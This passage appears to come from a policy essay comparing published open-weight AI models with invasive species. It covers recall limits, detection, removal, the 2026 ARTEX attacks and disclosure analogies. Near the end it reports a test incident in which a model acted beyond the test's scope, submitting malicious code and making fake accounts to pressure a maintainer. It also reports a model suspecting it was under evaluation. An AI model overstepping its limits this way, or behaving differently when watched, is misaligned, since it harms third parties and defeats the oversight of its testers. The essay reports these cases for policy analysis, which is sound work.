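The case for legal authority comes mainly from individual campaigns like the one in Darwin, where officials never fully settled who was liable for damage or whether owners should receive compensation. In Pluess and colleagues' analysis, difficult access, including to private land, did not predict failure. But only 19 campaigns reported serious trouble with access, and officials may not have attempted eradication where they expected owners to refuse entry.

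There is even less evidence on money, because Pluess and colleagues could find the cost of only 35 percent of their first 136 campaigns. A fund set up in advance at least removes one cause of delay, but governments find it hard to keep money set aside for emergencies that have not happened. In California, whose crews did the work in the weed table, budget cuts and staff shortages have weakened the pest-prevention system, according to Western Growers' *New report warns California's pest prevention system is falling behind growing threats*. The report puts the immediate need at more than $90 million, though farmers' groups like Western Growers have an interest in higher spending.

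Preventing re-entry is the most basic condition for eradication, because removing a species does little good if it soon comes back. *Progress toward environmental weed eradication in New Zealand* ranks it above the size of the infestation and the lifespan of the seeds. In Darwin, preventing re-entry became permanent work. In the two years after the campaign, inspectors checked 437 vessels and found the black-striped mussel on three foreign fishing boats and two visiting yachts.

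## Detection and response once weights are public

The officials who saved Darwin's marinas could close the lock gates, poison the water and inspect the boats. Nobody has comparable power over the copies of a published model. People can still detect some misuse and limit some of the harm, but they cannot remove the model.

### Why eradication fails

Published weights meet almost none of the five conditions on which eradication campaigns have depended.

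Copies of an open-weight model aren't confined to a bounded area. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote about it, and the copies could be on laptops, company servers or rented machines in any country. Nobody can count them either. Download totals don't show how many copies exist, because one company's automated systems may download the same file many times, while somebody else may download it once and pass it to fifty friends. A copy on a disconnected disk can't be detected over the internet.

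Legal authority is also missing. A recall would require the power to search private computers all over the world, and the developer usually has no right to demand the copies back. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that 61.4 percent of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face had permissive licences, which grant broad rights to use, change and pass on the model. Only 21.2 percent had a policy on acceptable use. They also doubt that weights are covered by copyright, because copyright requires a human author. If they are right, developers cannot rely on copyright claims to make websites remove copies.

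Police in England and Wales have more power over models made to generate child sexual abuse images. Mai and colleagues explain that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to create, possess or distribute such a model. The offence doesn't cover every model capable of producing these images, and no prosecution has yet tested how courts will tell the two kinds apart.

A model can return from a single surviving file. Suppose each person who downloads a model has a 1 percent chance of reposting it after the original disappears. After 100 downloads, there is a 37 percent chance that nobody will repost it. After 1,000, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. gpt-oss-120b was downloaded 3 million times a month, or 100 times every minute and a half. The remaining condition, having money ready, would achieve little because no amount of spending would find the copies.

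Quick removal might still work for an obscure derivative that only a few people have downloaded, much as crews can usually clear a very small patch of weeds. Removing a popular model works only while its weights are closed. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version.

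### What people can still observe

Hosting sites are the easiest place to look for signs of misuse. They record how often people download a model, which base model its maker says it came from, and sometimes users' example images. This information can show which models are popular and what some people use them for. But Mai and colleagues point out that much of it comes from the makers, who can easily falsify it. Download counts also don't show whether a model is popular with hospitals or with fraudsters. Some developers ask for contact details before a download, which gives them a list of the first recipients but not of anyone who gets a copy from those recipients.

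A botanist can identify an unlabelled plant from a specimen, and researchers can sometimes identify where a derivative model came from by comparing its weights with those of a suspected parent. Comparing a single pair takes little compute, but Casper and colleagues estimate that covering all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and thousands of new models may arrive each day. Most methods assume that a model has one parent, so they do not handle merged models. They also struggle with distillation because no weights carry over when somebody trains a model of a different design to imitate the original.

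Watermarks could make tracing easier. A hidden mark in an image can help police tell whether the owner of a seized computer made the image or downloaded it. Other marks identify a copy of the model itself. Some marks require an extra step during generation, which anyone running the model can switch off. Developers can build marks into the weights instead, but Casper and colleagues report that current watermarks can become undetectable after fine-tuning, merging or compression. Most repackaged copies are compressed, so people may well erase a watermark by accident. Someone who wants to mislead investigators could also try to copy one model's mark onto another's output.

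Developers seem to make little use of methods for tracing copies of their models. Casper and colleagues found no mention of any such method in the documentation of 16 popular open-weight models, although some developers may have used one without saying so.

Tse and colleagues recommend using records of abuse caught on closed services as indirect evidence of what people do with open-weight models. This evidence becomes less reliable as closed services get better at catching abuse, because banned customers may switch to open models. Recorded abuse would then fall while the total stayed the same.

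Victims can notice harm even if no one was monitoring the model, but they seldom learn which model was involved. Many attacks in autumn 2026 used ARTEX, a free program that directs a language model through the stages of a break-in. It works with any large language model, according to *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026). A victim who recognises the program's traffic may therefore still not know whether the attacker used an open or a closed model.

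Coincidences can also mislead people. The FBI issued its first ARTEX alert on 13 November, during several days of disruption to Microsoft's email, American air traffic and large banks. Stanton (2026) reported in *What is ARTEX?* that no evidence linked the outages to ARTEX. Counting them as AI attacks because of their timing would have greatly overstated the damage.

Police who seize a computer may find an image model on it without knowing the model's purpose. Running the model to find out could create new illegal images. Researchers have developed a method that avoids this for the small add-on files that specialise a model. They feed random noise through the model and the add-on, then classify the resulting internal activity without producing a picture. Mai and colleagues say such methods still need to work on other types of model and withstand deliberate evasion. A new legal defence will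 let approved organisations in England and Wales test whether models can produce illegal images, but it is not yet in operation.

### Responses that need no recall

Tse and colleagues accept that if a model turns out to be unacceptably dangerous after release, its developer cannot fix the problem alone. They see the sites that distribute models and the companies that run them as the main remaining points of control.

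A hosting site can delete a model's page, which makes the model harder to find, especially for people who lack the skill to make their own. Deleting a base model that many harmful derivatives come from could achieve more than deleting the derivatives one by one. But sites have trouble finding the models that break their rules. They can find abusive images with perceptual hashes, short fingerprints that match similar-looking pictures, but no equivalent exists for a model made to produce sexual images of a particular person. If a victim reports such a model, the site cannot safely check the claim by running it, because that might create more images of the victim.

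The law is clearer for images than for models. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove abusive images within 48 hours of a valid request. It is unsettled whether a model's weights could count as images under such laws. The answer may depend on whether someone can recover a specific picture from the weights.

Removal deprives researchers and other lawful users of the official download and its documentation. It can also make monitoring harder. While a harmful derivative is on a public site, researchers can count downloads and compare its weights with those of other models. If its users move to a private forum, researchers lose that information. Removal therefore makes more sense when a model's main users depend on easy access than when they are a small, determined group who will keep it anyway.

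Limits on commercial hosting could do more, at least for large models. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro would fit on a large external hard drive, but to run the model, most users have to rent powerful machines or pay a company to run it for them. Such a company can check its customers' identities, watch for abuse and close accounts. This restores some of the control the developer gave up and comes closer to containment than any other option after publication.

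Checks by hosting companies would leave large gaps. Small models can run on laptops, and people who make models without safeguards favour small ones. Criminals can use stolen accounts or find a host that doesn't check its customers. A firm that only rents out machines may not know what its customers run on them unless it inspects their work, which many customers would reasonably refuse. Lawful users would also lose some privacy, and identity checks would burden small hosting companies more than large ones.

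Export controls are less precise. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that they can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, where a few suppliers control something that many people need. Advanced chips, large computing services and weights that a developer has not yet published fit this description, but weights that anyone can download do not.

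A closed model is much easier to withdraw than one whose weights are public. On 12 June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including American customers the order was not meant to restrict. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the order as a secret letter that "effectively withdrew a technology globally", although it is unsettled whether answering a foreign user's question counts as an export.

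The next day Z.AI released the weights of GLM-5.2. The timing was probably a coincidence, since no company can train such a model overnight, though an article in Lawfare calls the release the market's reply. For hacking, GLM-5.2 was a poor substitute because it was several months behind the best closed models. But it gave former customers a model that no one could shut off by sending a letter to one company.

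Controls on open-weight models themselves have few clear advantages. Just Security published an argument that they would be porous and could disrupt innovation, and that governments should instead judge each model's risk before deciding how it may be released. An article in Tech Policy Press favours banning dangerous models that fail a safety review. It quotes a common objection that an American ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers. The objection is slightly overstated, because a ban would also stop American sites from hosting the model, which would hinder casual misuse. But it would hardly affect a skilled criminal abroad, while lawful users would comply and lose access to the model.

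Warnings burden lawful users of AI much less. In December the FBI published 102 internet addresses linked to attacks, along with technical signs that identify ARTEX, as Constantin (2026) reports in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*. Attackers can change their addresses and alter the program, so a list like this soon goes out of date. The FBI also advises organisations to isolate affected systems automatically and have a person approve payments, which should stay useful for longer. False alarms will sometimes cut off machines doing ordinary work, but that burden falls on the organisations under threat, not on the people using the models.

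Fixing a software flaw helps against every attacker who relies on it, whichever AI model they use. In November the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the previous month. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) adds that large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update. AI helps to find these flaws, so the abilities that worry defenders also speed up repairs. But a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was, as the Firefox experiment found. Every organisation using the software then has to install the fix quickly, including those that have never used an AI model.

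Other kinds of misuse cannot be fixed with a software update. Companies that make DNA to order can check requests for dangerous sequences, which makes it harder to turn a model's instructions into a biological weapon. Tse and colleagues include this measure among society's defences. There is no similar later stage at which to stop the harm from abusive images.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

The history of ARTEX shows who detects AI-assisted attacks and who can respond to them. ARTEX is software with no weights of its own, so its history is only indirect evidence about models. But people could copy it freely, as they can open weights, and its developer later tried to withdraw it.

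ARTEX appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in August 2026 under a Chinese security engineer's account, according to Greig, though another report puts the release in July. The FBI dates the first malicious use to August. But on 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates and nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, when the NCSC's head warned of a coming surge, experts still had not seen a matching rise in attackers' use of software flaws.

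Three weeks later the NCSC said that a rise had already begun. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November, described what staff had seen since September, and Martin (2026) gives the main findings in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. Organisations in several sectors had reported attacks by people using ARTEX and similar programs, which security teams had built to test their own defences. Attackers were combining these programs with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", meaning people who sell unauthorised access to closed models.

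The public statement therefore came eight to twelve weeks after the rise began. That delay is much shorter than most lag phases in plants, and it seems to reflect mainly the time taken to detect and announce attacks already under way. The earlier statements were not necessarily wrong, since a rise in AI-assisted attacks on old weaknesses is different from a rise in attacks on newly discovered flaws. But anyone who took the official silence in October as evidence of safety would have been misled.

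The European Commission detected the first signs of a cyberattack on 22 October and took several services offline to protect them. The EU's computer emergency team reportedly identified the AI tool used in the attack as ARTEX. The Commission's payroll and other staff systems were disrupted for more than ten days, according to Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*. The Commission confirmed the attack publicly on 19 November, four weeks after detecting it and only after press reports. It had full authority over its own computers, so it could act on them at once, but it had no power over the program or the model behind the attack.

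ARTEX's developer controlled only the program's GitHub page. On 8 October he said that other people had abused the program and denied responsibility for their crimes. He later removed it from GitHub, but the FBI reported in November that it was still spreading through modified versions, archived copies and a commercial edition.

Some figures suggest that use of ARTEX grew after its developer took the page down. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), which relays a report by The Hacker News, cites a count of ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between 1 June and 24 November. Of the 8,427 panels found, 7,596 (90 percent) first appeared after 8 October. Some belonged to researchers or security teams, and we can't tell from the count what would have happened if the page had stayed up. Still, removing the original did not stop new people from running the program. A popular model's weights would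 probably be just as hard to withdraw, although very large files are less convenient to store and share.

Government agencies could mostly inform and assist. The FBI shared technical details in November and widened its warning in December, and the American cybersecurity agency CISA helped organisations that had been attacked. They could do this without knowing which model the attackers had used. Removing every open-weight model would not have ended the attacks, because some of the attackers were buying illegal access to closed models. The NCSC gave no figures for how many used each route. A company running a closed model can cut off a reseller when it finds one, but the developer of an open-weight model can't do the same because attackers don't need an account with it.

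The NCSC found that standard good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. None of the weaknesses were new, and the programs made so much noise on a network that defenders could easily detect them. This is encouraging for well-run organisations, but many others have neglected the same basic precautions for years, and automated attackers now find their mistakes within minutes. The finding may also be somewhat too optimistic, because the NCSC can describe only attacks that somebody noticed. It warned that later programs might be quieter.

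The finding could also become outdated quickly. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which says that newer models change the risks for all organisations. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarises the new advice as exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing fixes within hours. Shortly before the NCSC's publication, two closed OpenAI models had beaten AISI's hardest simulated network, which had no planted flaw. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, attackers could download something similar by mid-2027.

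### Protecting targets instead of removing models

Some of the seven steps that biologists follow after a new species arrives still work for published weights. The last two mostly do not.

| Step | What remains possible for a published model |
|---|---|
| Search | People can search public sites and watch for attacks, but not find private copies |
| Report | Victims and companies can report misuse to an agency |
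| Identify | Investigators can often name the attack program, but seldom the model |
| Assess | Agencies can estimate some of the harm, but not where the copies are |
| Decide | Governments and hosts can choose a response, though no single body is in charge |
| Remove | Hosts can delete pages and close accounts, but not recall copies |
| Check | A host can confirm that its own site is clear, but nobody can confirm that no copies remain |

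When a weed has spread too far to eradicate, land managers can still try to contain it or protect the places they value most. Containment needs a boundary, so for models it is realistic only where people depend on a limited number of hosts to run them. That is true of the largest models for now, but containment will become less practical as hardware gets cheaper and smaller models gain the same capabilities.

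Protecting valued places is a better fit for hacking, because the target meets several conditions that the model does not. A hospital's network has a boundary, and the hospital can list its machines, has the authority to change them and can check whether a repair worked. It cannot stop new attackers from arriving, so the work has to continue, much as inspectors in Darwin kept checking boats after the mussels were gone. The hospital bears the costs, though it may have gained nothing from the model's publication.

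This approach would also help against biological weapons if attackers had to buy materials from a few suppliers who check orders. It offers much less protection against abusive images, because an offender can make them on a private computer without using anything a defender controls. Keeping the ability out of a model before release matters more here, because after release defenders can mostly only remove images and prosecute the people who made them.

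## Arguments about where the comparison fails

The comparison between published weights and the mussels in Darwin mostly failed, but it was still useful because each missing condition helped explain why a recall would fail. Scholars who compare AI with nuclear weapons have also found the comparison useful despite the differences. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz found that many of them use the comparison in ways that don't require the two technologies to be very similar, although critics often say they are too different for the comparison to help.

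Some writers on AI borrow concepts from nuclear policy, such as deterrence, and others take warnings from its failures. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A treaty that locked in one country's lead in AI might fail for the same reason. Some writers conclude that a policy that succeeded for nuclear weapons would not work for AI, because inspectors can track uranium much more easily than software. Others point out that governments once seriously discussed giving up the bomb, which makes bold proposals for AI seem less outlandish.

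Several lessons from invasion biology also hold even if models and species have little in common. The base-rate formula applies to any rare harm. The distinction between inherent and prolonged lags would help someone read a chart of model downloads even if no model had ever shown a prolonged lag. But anyone who applies the 40-year average lag for plants to a model is assuming that models and plants spread in much the same way.

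Hatz also notes that nuclear history happened only once, so nobody can check what would have followed from different choices. Biologists can compare thousands of introductions, which makes their conclusions about species more reliable but no more likely to hold for models.

### Reproduction and copying

Plants reproduce without human help, but a model does nothing until somebody copies or runs it. This weakens the lesson that anything scarce may be in the early stage of rapid growth. Sahara mustard doubled its range about every eight years because the plants kept reproducing. A model has no similar mechanism that would take it from 100 users this year to 200 next year, and its users may well have moved to a newer model by then.

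People spread some plants by choice, as they do AI models, so the contrast between the two is less sharp than it sounds. Kudzu covered so much of the American South partly because promoters urged farmers to plant it, though it kept growing after farmers lost interest.

Human choices can also change much faster than a plant's growth rate. The monthly output of models without safeguards nearly quadrupled after somebody automated their production. Counting the existing copies would have done little to predict that increase. Someone trying to predict a model's spread should therefore watch new tools and falling costs more closely than a botanist would need to.

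Some people expect models to start copying themselves. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* reports on a study warning that AI systems able to evolve could reproduce faster than any biological species. A forum post, *The Next Ecology*, predicts "a self-replicating ecology of digital life" before superintelligence. If these predictions are right, the comparison with species will become much closer. For now, a self-copying model would need machines to run on. The most capable open-weight models need expensive machines, whose owners would probably notice the lost capacity. Copies of a small model would be harder to notice but less capable.

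### The size of the first release

Most introduced species start with a few individuals. If ten plants escaped from a garden and their number doubled every three years, it would take about 55 years to reach 3 million. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b 3 million times a month. Even if most of those downloads were repeats, a popular model has no period in which it exists in only a few places. This difference weakens the case for early removal more than any other, because the most successful eradication campaigns dealt with tiny infestations. Early removal could still make sense for an obscure derivative.

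Finding no misuse is also stronger evidence of safety when a model has many users. Suppose one user in 10,000 would use a model for fraud if it helped. A model with a million users would have about 100 such people. If investigators looked for fraud for a year and found none, the model probably wasn't much help to fraudsters, or they preferred something else. With only 100 users, there would be a 99 percent chance that none was a fraudster, so finding no fraud would mean almost nothing. The claim that an absence of known misuse is weak evidence of safety is therefore too strong for common kinds of misuse of a popular model. It remains reasonable for biological weapons, which very few people want to make and which take a long time to prepare.

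### Harm that depends on a person's decision

Harm from a model mostly depends on someone choosing to cause it, whereas kudzu smothers a forest without anyone deciding that it should. Society therefore has chances to step in after a model's release that it does not have with a weed. The law can deter the person, police can arrest them, a hosting company can close their account, and a DNA supplier can refuse their order. These later chances weaken the lesson that almost everything depends on screening before release.

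How much these later measures help depends on who gains from the release. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who may gain most from a publication because they are skilled enough to use it but not to have produced the knowledge themselves. They think published weights are especially useful to people who cannot afford to train a model. Such people may also lack the money, materials or contacts to carry out the rest of a harmful plan, so blocking access to these can still stop them.

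Human choice also makes some harms worse. Seeds land wherever wind or birds carry them, while an attacker can look for a hospital that has not updated its software. The threat of punishment has little effect on attackers who are anonymous or live in a country that will not prosecute them. Punishment also comes too late to help the victims of a pandemic.

AI models might cause some harm that nobody decided to cause. In July 2026 AISI discovered that models had acted against real people during its hacking tests. The testers had asked Claude Mythos 5, running without its usual safeguards and with internet access, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst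 case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says the incident caused no real-world harm.

People had started those runs and left the internet connection open, so their decisions still mattered. But nobody had intended the attack, so punishing bad intentions would not have helped. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a key remedy for unintended harm is to fix the technology itself. The developer of a closed model can do that for every customer at once, while the publisher of an open-weight model can do it reliably only before release. The comparison with weeds therefore fits accidents better than crimes, and testing before release matters more. Unlike a plant, a model may detect that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports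 that a pre-release version of the closed model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

### Use by defenders

Unlike kudzu, a released model can help people defend against the harm it enables. For example, a company can use the model to find flaws in its own software before an attacker does. The screening calculation should therefore count the loss from a harmful release as the extra damage attackers do minus the damage defenders prevent with the same model. A high score on a hacking test is not enough to tell which is larger.

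Shevlane and Dafoe give several conditions under which a publication helps defenders. The defenders must not already have the knowledge, they must be able to use it, and there must be a good defence that is cheap enough to spread widely. Often these conditions are not met. For example, the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker, and details of how to make a virus may not lead to a vaccine.

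Even a defence built from the model itself can backfire. In 2019 researchers at the University of Washington released Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, partly because it could also help detect them. But when they filtered out the articles the detector recognised, the rest were harder to detect unless they retrained the detector on many of them. A criminal with a copy of the detector could filter articles the same way.

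Defenders do not always need the weights. The organisations that used Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws got a head start because Anthropic gave them access while keeping the model closed. Open release matters more to defenders a company would not think to invite.

### The dispute over invasion language

Some critics say the vocabulary of invasion biology mixes facts with values and encourages hostility to anything new. In 2024 Pereyra and colleagues read the introductions of 300 papers on the ecological effects of introduced species. They judged that 66 percent treated the species only as a conservation problem, 33 percent were neutral and 1 percent were positive. The share of papers with negative introductions was similar across types of species, habitats and regions, which they took as evidence of bias throughout the field.

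Simberloff, Bortolus and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic and persistent bias against invasion science*, replied that a paper's introduction explains why its topic matters, often because of possible damage, and that other parts may be more balanced. Only two people had scored each introduction, or three when the first two disagreed, and other readers might have judged differently. Simberloff and colleagues also argued that biologists consider every introduced species potentially harmful, rather than harmful, because nobody has assessed most of them, and some that at first looked harmless, or stayed scarce for years, went on to do damage.

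These are good objections to the survey, but they don't rule out bias. Simberloff and colleagues also cite the IPBES finding that 85 percent of documented impacts were negative, but that figure would be inflated if researchers mostly look for damage.

The reply compares introduced species to actinic keratoses, rough patches of skin that can turn into cancer. By one estimate only 0.6 percent do so in a year, and more than half may disappear without treatment, yet most doctors treat them immediately. The reasoning is the same as in the screening arithmetic, since treatment is a small burden compared with a possible death. It fits AI models less well because people claim benefits for models and, as the reply acknowledges, nobody does for keratoses. In one respect, though, the case for caution is stronger for models, because a developer cannot withdraw a published model, while a doctor who waits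 can often still treat the patch later.

Invasion scientists have made some of the critics' points themselves. In *Conceptual and Ethical Considerations in Invasion Science*, Haubrock, Parker and colleagues complain that researchers often call a species invasive without specific evidence. They also say that the field has no agreed threshold for harm, and that competition for funding may reward researchers who make the problem sound permanent. They cite the Australian redclaw crayfish as a mixed case, because it damages fishing nets in parts of Africa, Asia and South America but also gives poor communities food and income.

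The language of invasion causes more trouble when it is applied to people. Ahmed et al. (2025) found parallels between biological invasions and human migration that they considered "potentially fruitful to explore". Other scientists responded that the comparison was flawed and open to political misuse. Undark's *Invasion Metaphors in Conservation Biology Pose Real-World Risk* describes how nationalist newspapers in Britain used stories about invasive species to stir up anti-immigrant feeling before the Brexit vote. Laura Meyerson, who helped write the response to Ahmed et al. and had also signed the reply to Pereyra and colleagues, defends the study of invasions but says its frameworks were never designed for people.

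People already use the same language about AI. A 2026 opinion piece in GeekWire lists "invasive species" among the features of AI at a very large scale, along with tipping points and linked failures. This use could repeat two of the faults the critics describe.

The word "invasive" can make wide use sound like proof of harm, for example if someone applied it to the most-used models on OpenRouter. Calling a model potentially harmful gives little information, because nearly every capable model could cause harm. Developers need to know how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

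Invasion language also draws attention to where something came from. Origin matters in biology because a species may have left its natural enemies behind when it moved. A model's origin matters in some ways, such as which laws its developer must follow, but it is a poor guide to what a criminal could do with the weights. Since many popular open-weight models are Chinese, talk of invasion could easily lead people to treat nationality as a measure of danger. Companies that sell closed models would also benefit if people came to see open ones as pests.

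The practices could still be useful if the comparison has these faults, because a developer can test a model, estimate a base rate and plan for delayed harm without relying on invasion biology.

### Two comparisons that may fit better

Weeds lack some features that published weights share with two other kinds of deliberate release. One is biological control, in which people release a natural enemy to reduce a pest. The other is software vulnerability disclosure, in which researchers publish flaws they have found.

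| Feature | Weed | Biological control agent | Disclosed software flaw | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do people want it to spread widely? | Rarely | Yes, where the pest lives | Yes, once a fix exists | Yes |
| Does it spread without human help? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Does harm need an attacker? | No | No | Yes | Usually |
| Can defenders use it? | No | Yes, against the pest | Yes, to write a fix | Sometimes |
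| Can anyone undo the release? | Sometimes, while it is scarce | Rarely | No, but a fix can make it harmless | No |

#### Biological control agents

Gardeners who import a shrub want it to stay in the garden. But scientists who release an insect to control a pest want it to breed, spread and persist, much as a developer wants people to use a model widely. The benefits of both the insect and the model come from their spread, so preventing that spread would reduce the benefits.

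Scientists also test for particular kinds of harm before they release such an insect. They usually keep a weed-eating insect in quarantine and offer it crops and close relatives of the weed to see what else it will eat. Because this host-range test measures behaviour directly, it resembles the capability tests for models more than the weed questionnaire does.

*Predator interference effects on biological control* (2015), a mathematical study, says that many predators introduced for biological control keep pests scarce, but it calls the practice "risky business" because the predator may attack other species. *Biological control via "ecological" damping* (2015) cites estimates that about 16 percent of parasitoids released in the United States, and up to 37.5 percent of those released in Canada, attack species other than the target. Parasitoids are insects whose young develop on or inside another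 insect and kill it. The estimates include minor attacks, so they can't be compared directly with the share of plants that become serious weeds.

The main lesson is to prefer releasing specialists. An insect that can live on only one weed has little opportunity to do other damage, while the cane toad ate almost anything it could swallow. A general-purpose language model is more like the toad, because it has too many uses for anyone to test them all. But specialization is not enough to make a model safe, because one that only designs proteins could still help someone design a dangerous protein.

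Host-range tests also assume that the insect will keep roughly the same diet after its release. That diet can evolve, but usually slowly, whereas a user can fine-tune a model for a new purpose in an afternoon. A test of the original weights is therefore less reliable than a host-range test, unless testers also try to alter the model.

The damping study mathematically models a way to control an invader without releasing a new enemy, which could have side effects. The method is to give the invader's main food source a refuge and change the conditions outside it. Before a release, a developer could similarly ask whether a closed service would provide most of an AI model's benefits without making the weights permanently available.

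#### Disclosure of software vulnerabilities

Published weights resemble a disclosed software flaw in ways that weeds and insects do not. Both are information, so people copy them by choice and nobody can take them back. Attackers and defenders can both use them.

Security researchers usually tell the software's maker about a flaw before publishing the details, which they do when a fix is ready or after a set delay. OpenAI borrowed this approach in February 2019, when it withheld the full weights of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called the staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that withholding the weights was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that security researchers often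 delay publication by only about a month, while OpenAI was waiting several months.

Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI researchers borrowed software security's disclosure rules too readily. Disclosure usually helps software security because programmers can often fix a flaw within weeks, the fix removes the problem completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers might also have found the flaw without the disclosure. Other fields lack some of these advantages. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible because the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system.

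Many kinds of AI misuse are more like the master key. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and very hard to change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that a significant share of AI publications would do more harm than good to security. They left out other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress, so their conclusion does not mean researchers should withhold all of that work.

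Their argument dates from 2020, when language models could do little hacking, and its conclusion now depends on which ability is in question. Programmers can fix the software flaws that models find, so the case for giving defenders early access is fairly strong. But a published model, unlike a disclosed flaw, can keep finding new weaknesses, including in software that nobody has written yet, so fixing everything it finds this month would not make the weights harmless.

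Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" The question is a useful check on judging each release only by its marginal risk, since every developer could use the same excuse. It is less useful when a developer's competitors have already decided to publish, because withholding the model would then prevent little harm.

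The part of vulnerability disclosure most worth copying is probably the reason for the delay, which is to give somebody time to repair the software. The developer of a model that is good at hacking could give important software projects access first, then publish the weights after the projects had fixed the most serious flaws the model found. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 12 days after the model launched, a shorter delay than even the one month Gokaslan mentioned. For a model that imitates voices, a delay would help only if banks and employers used the time to stop relying on voices as proof of identity.
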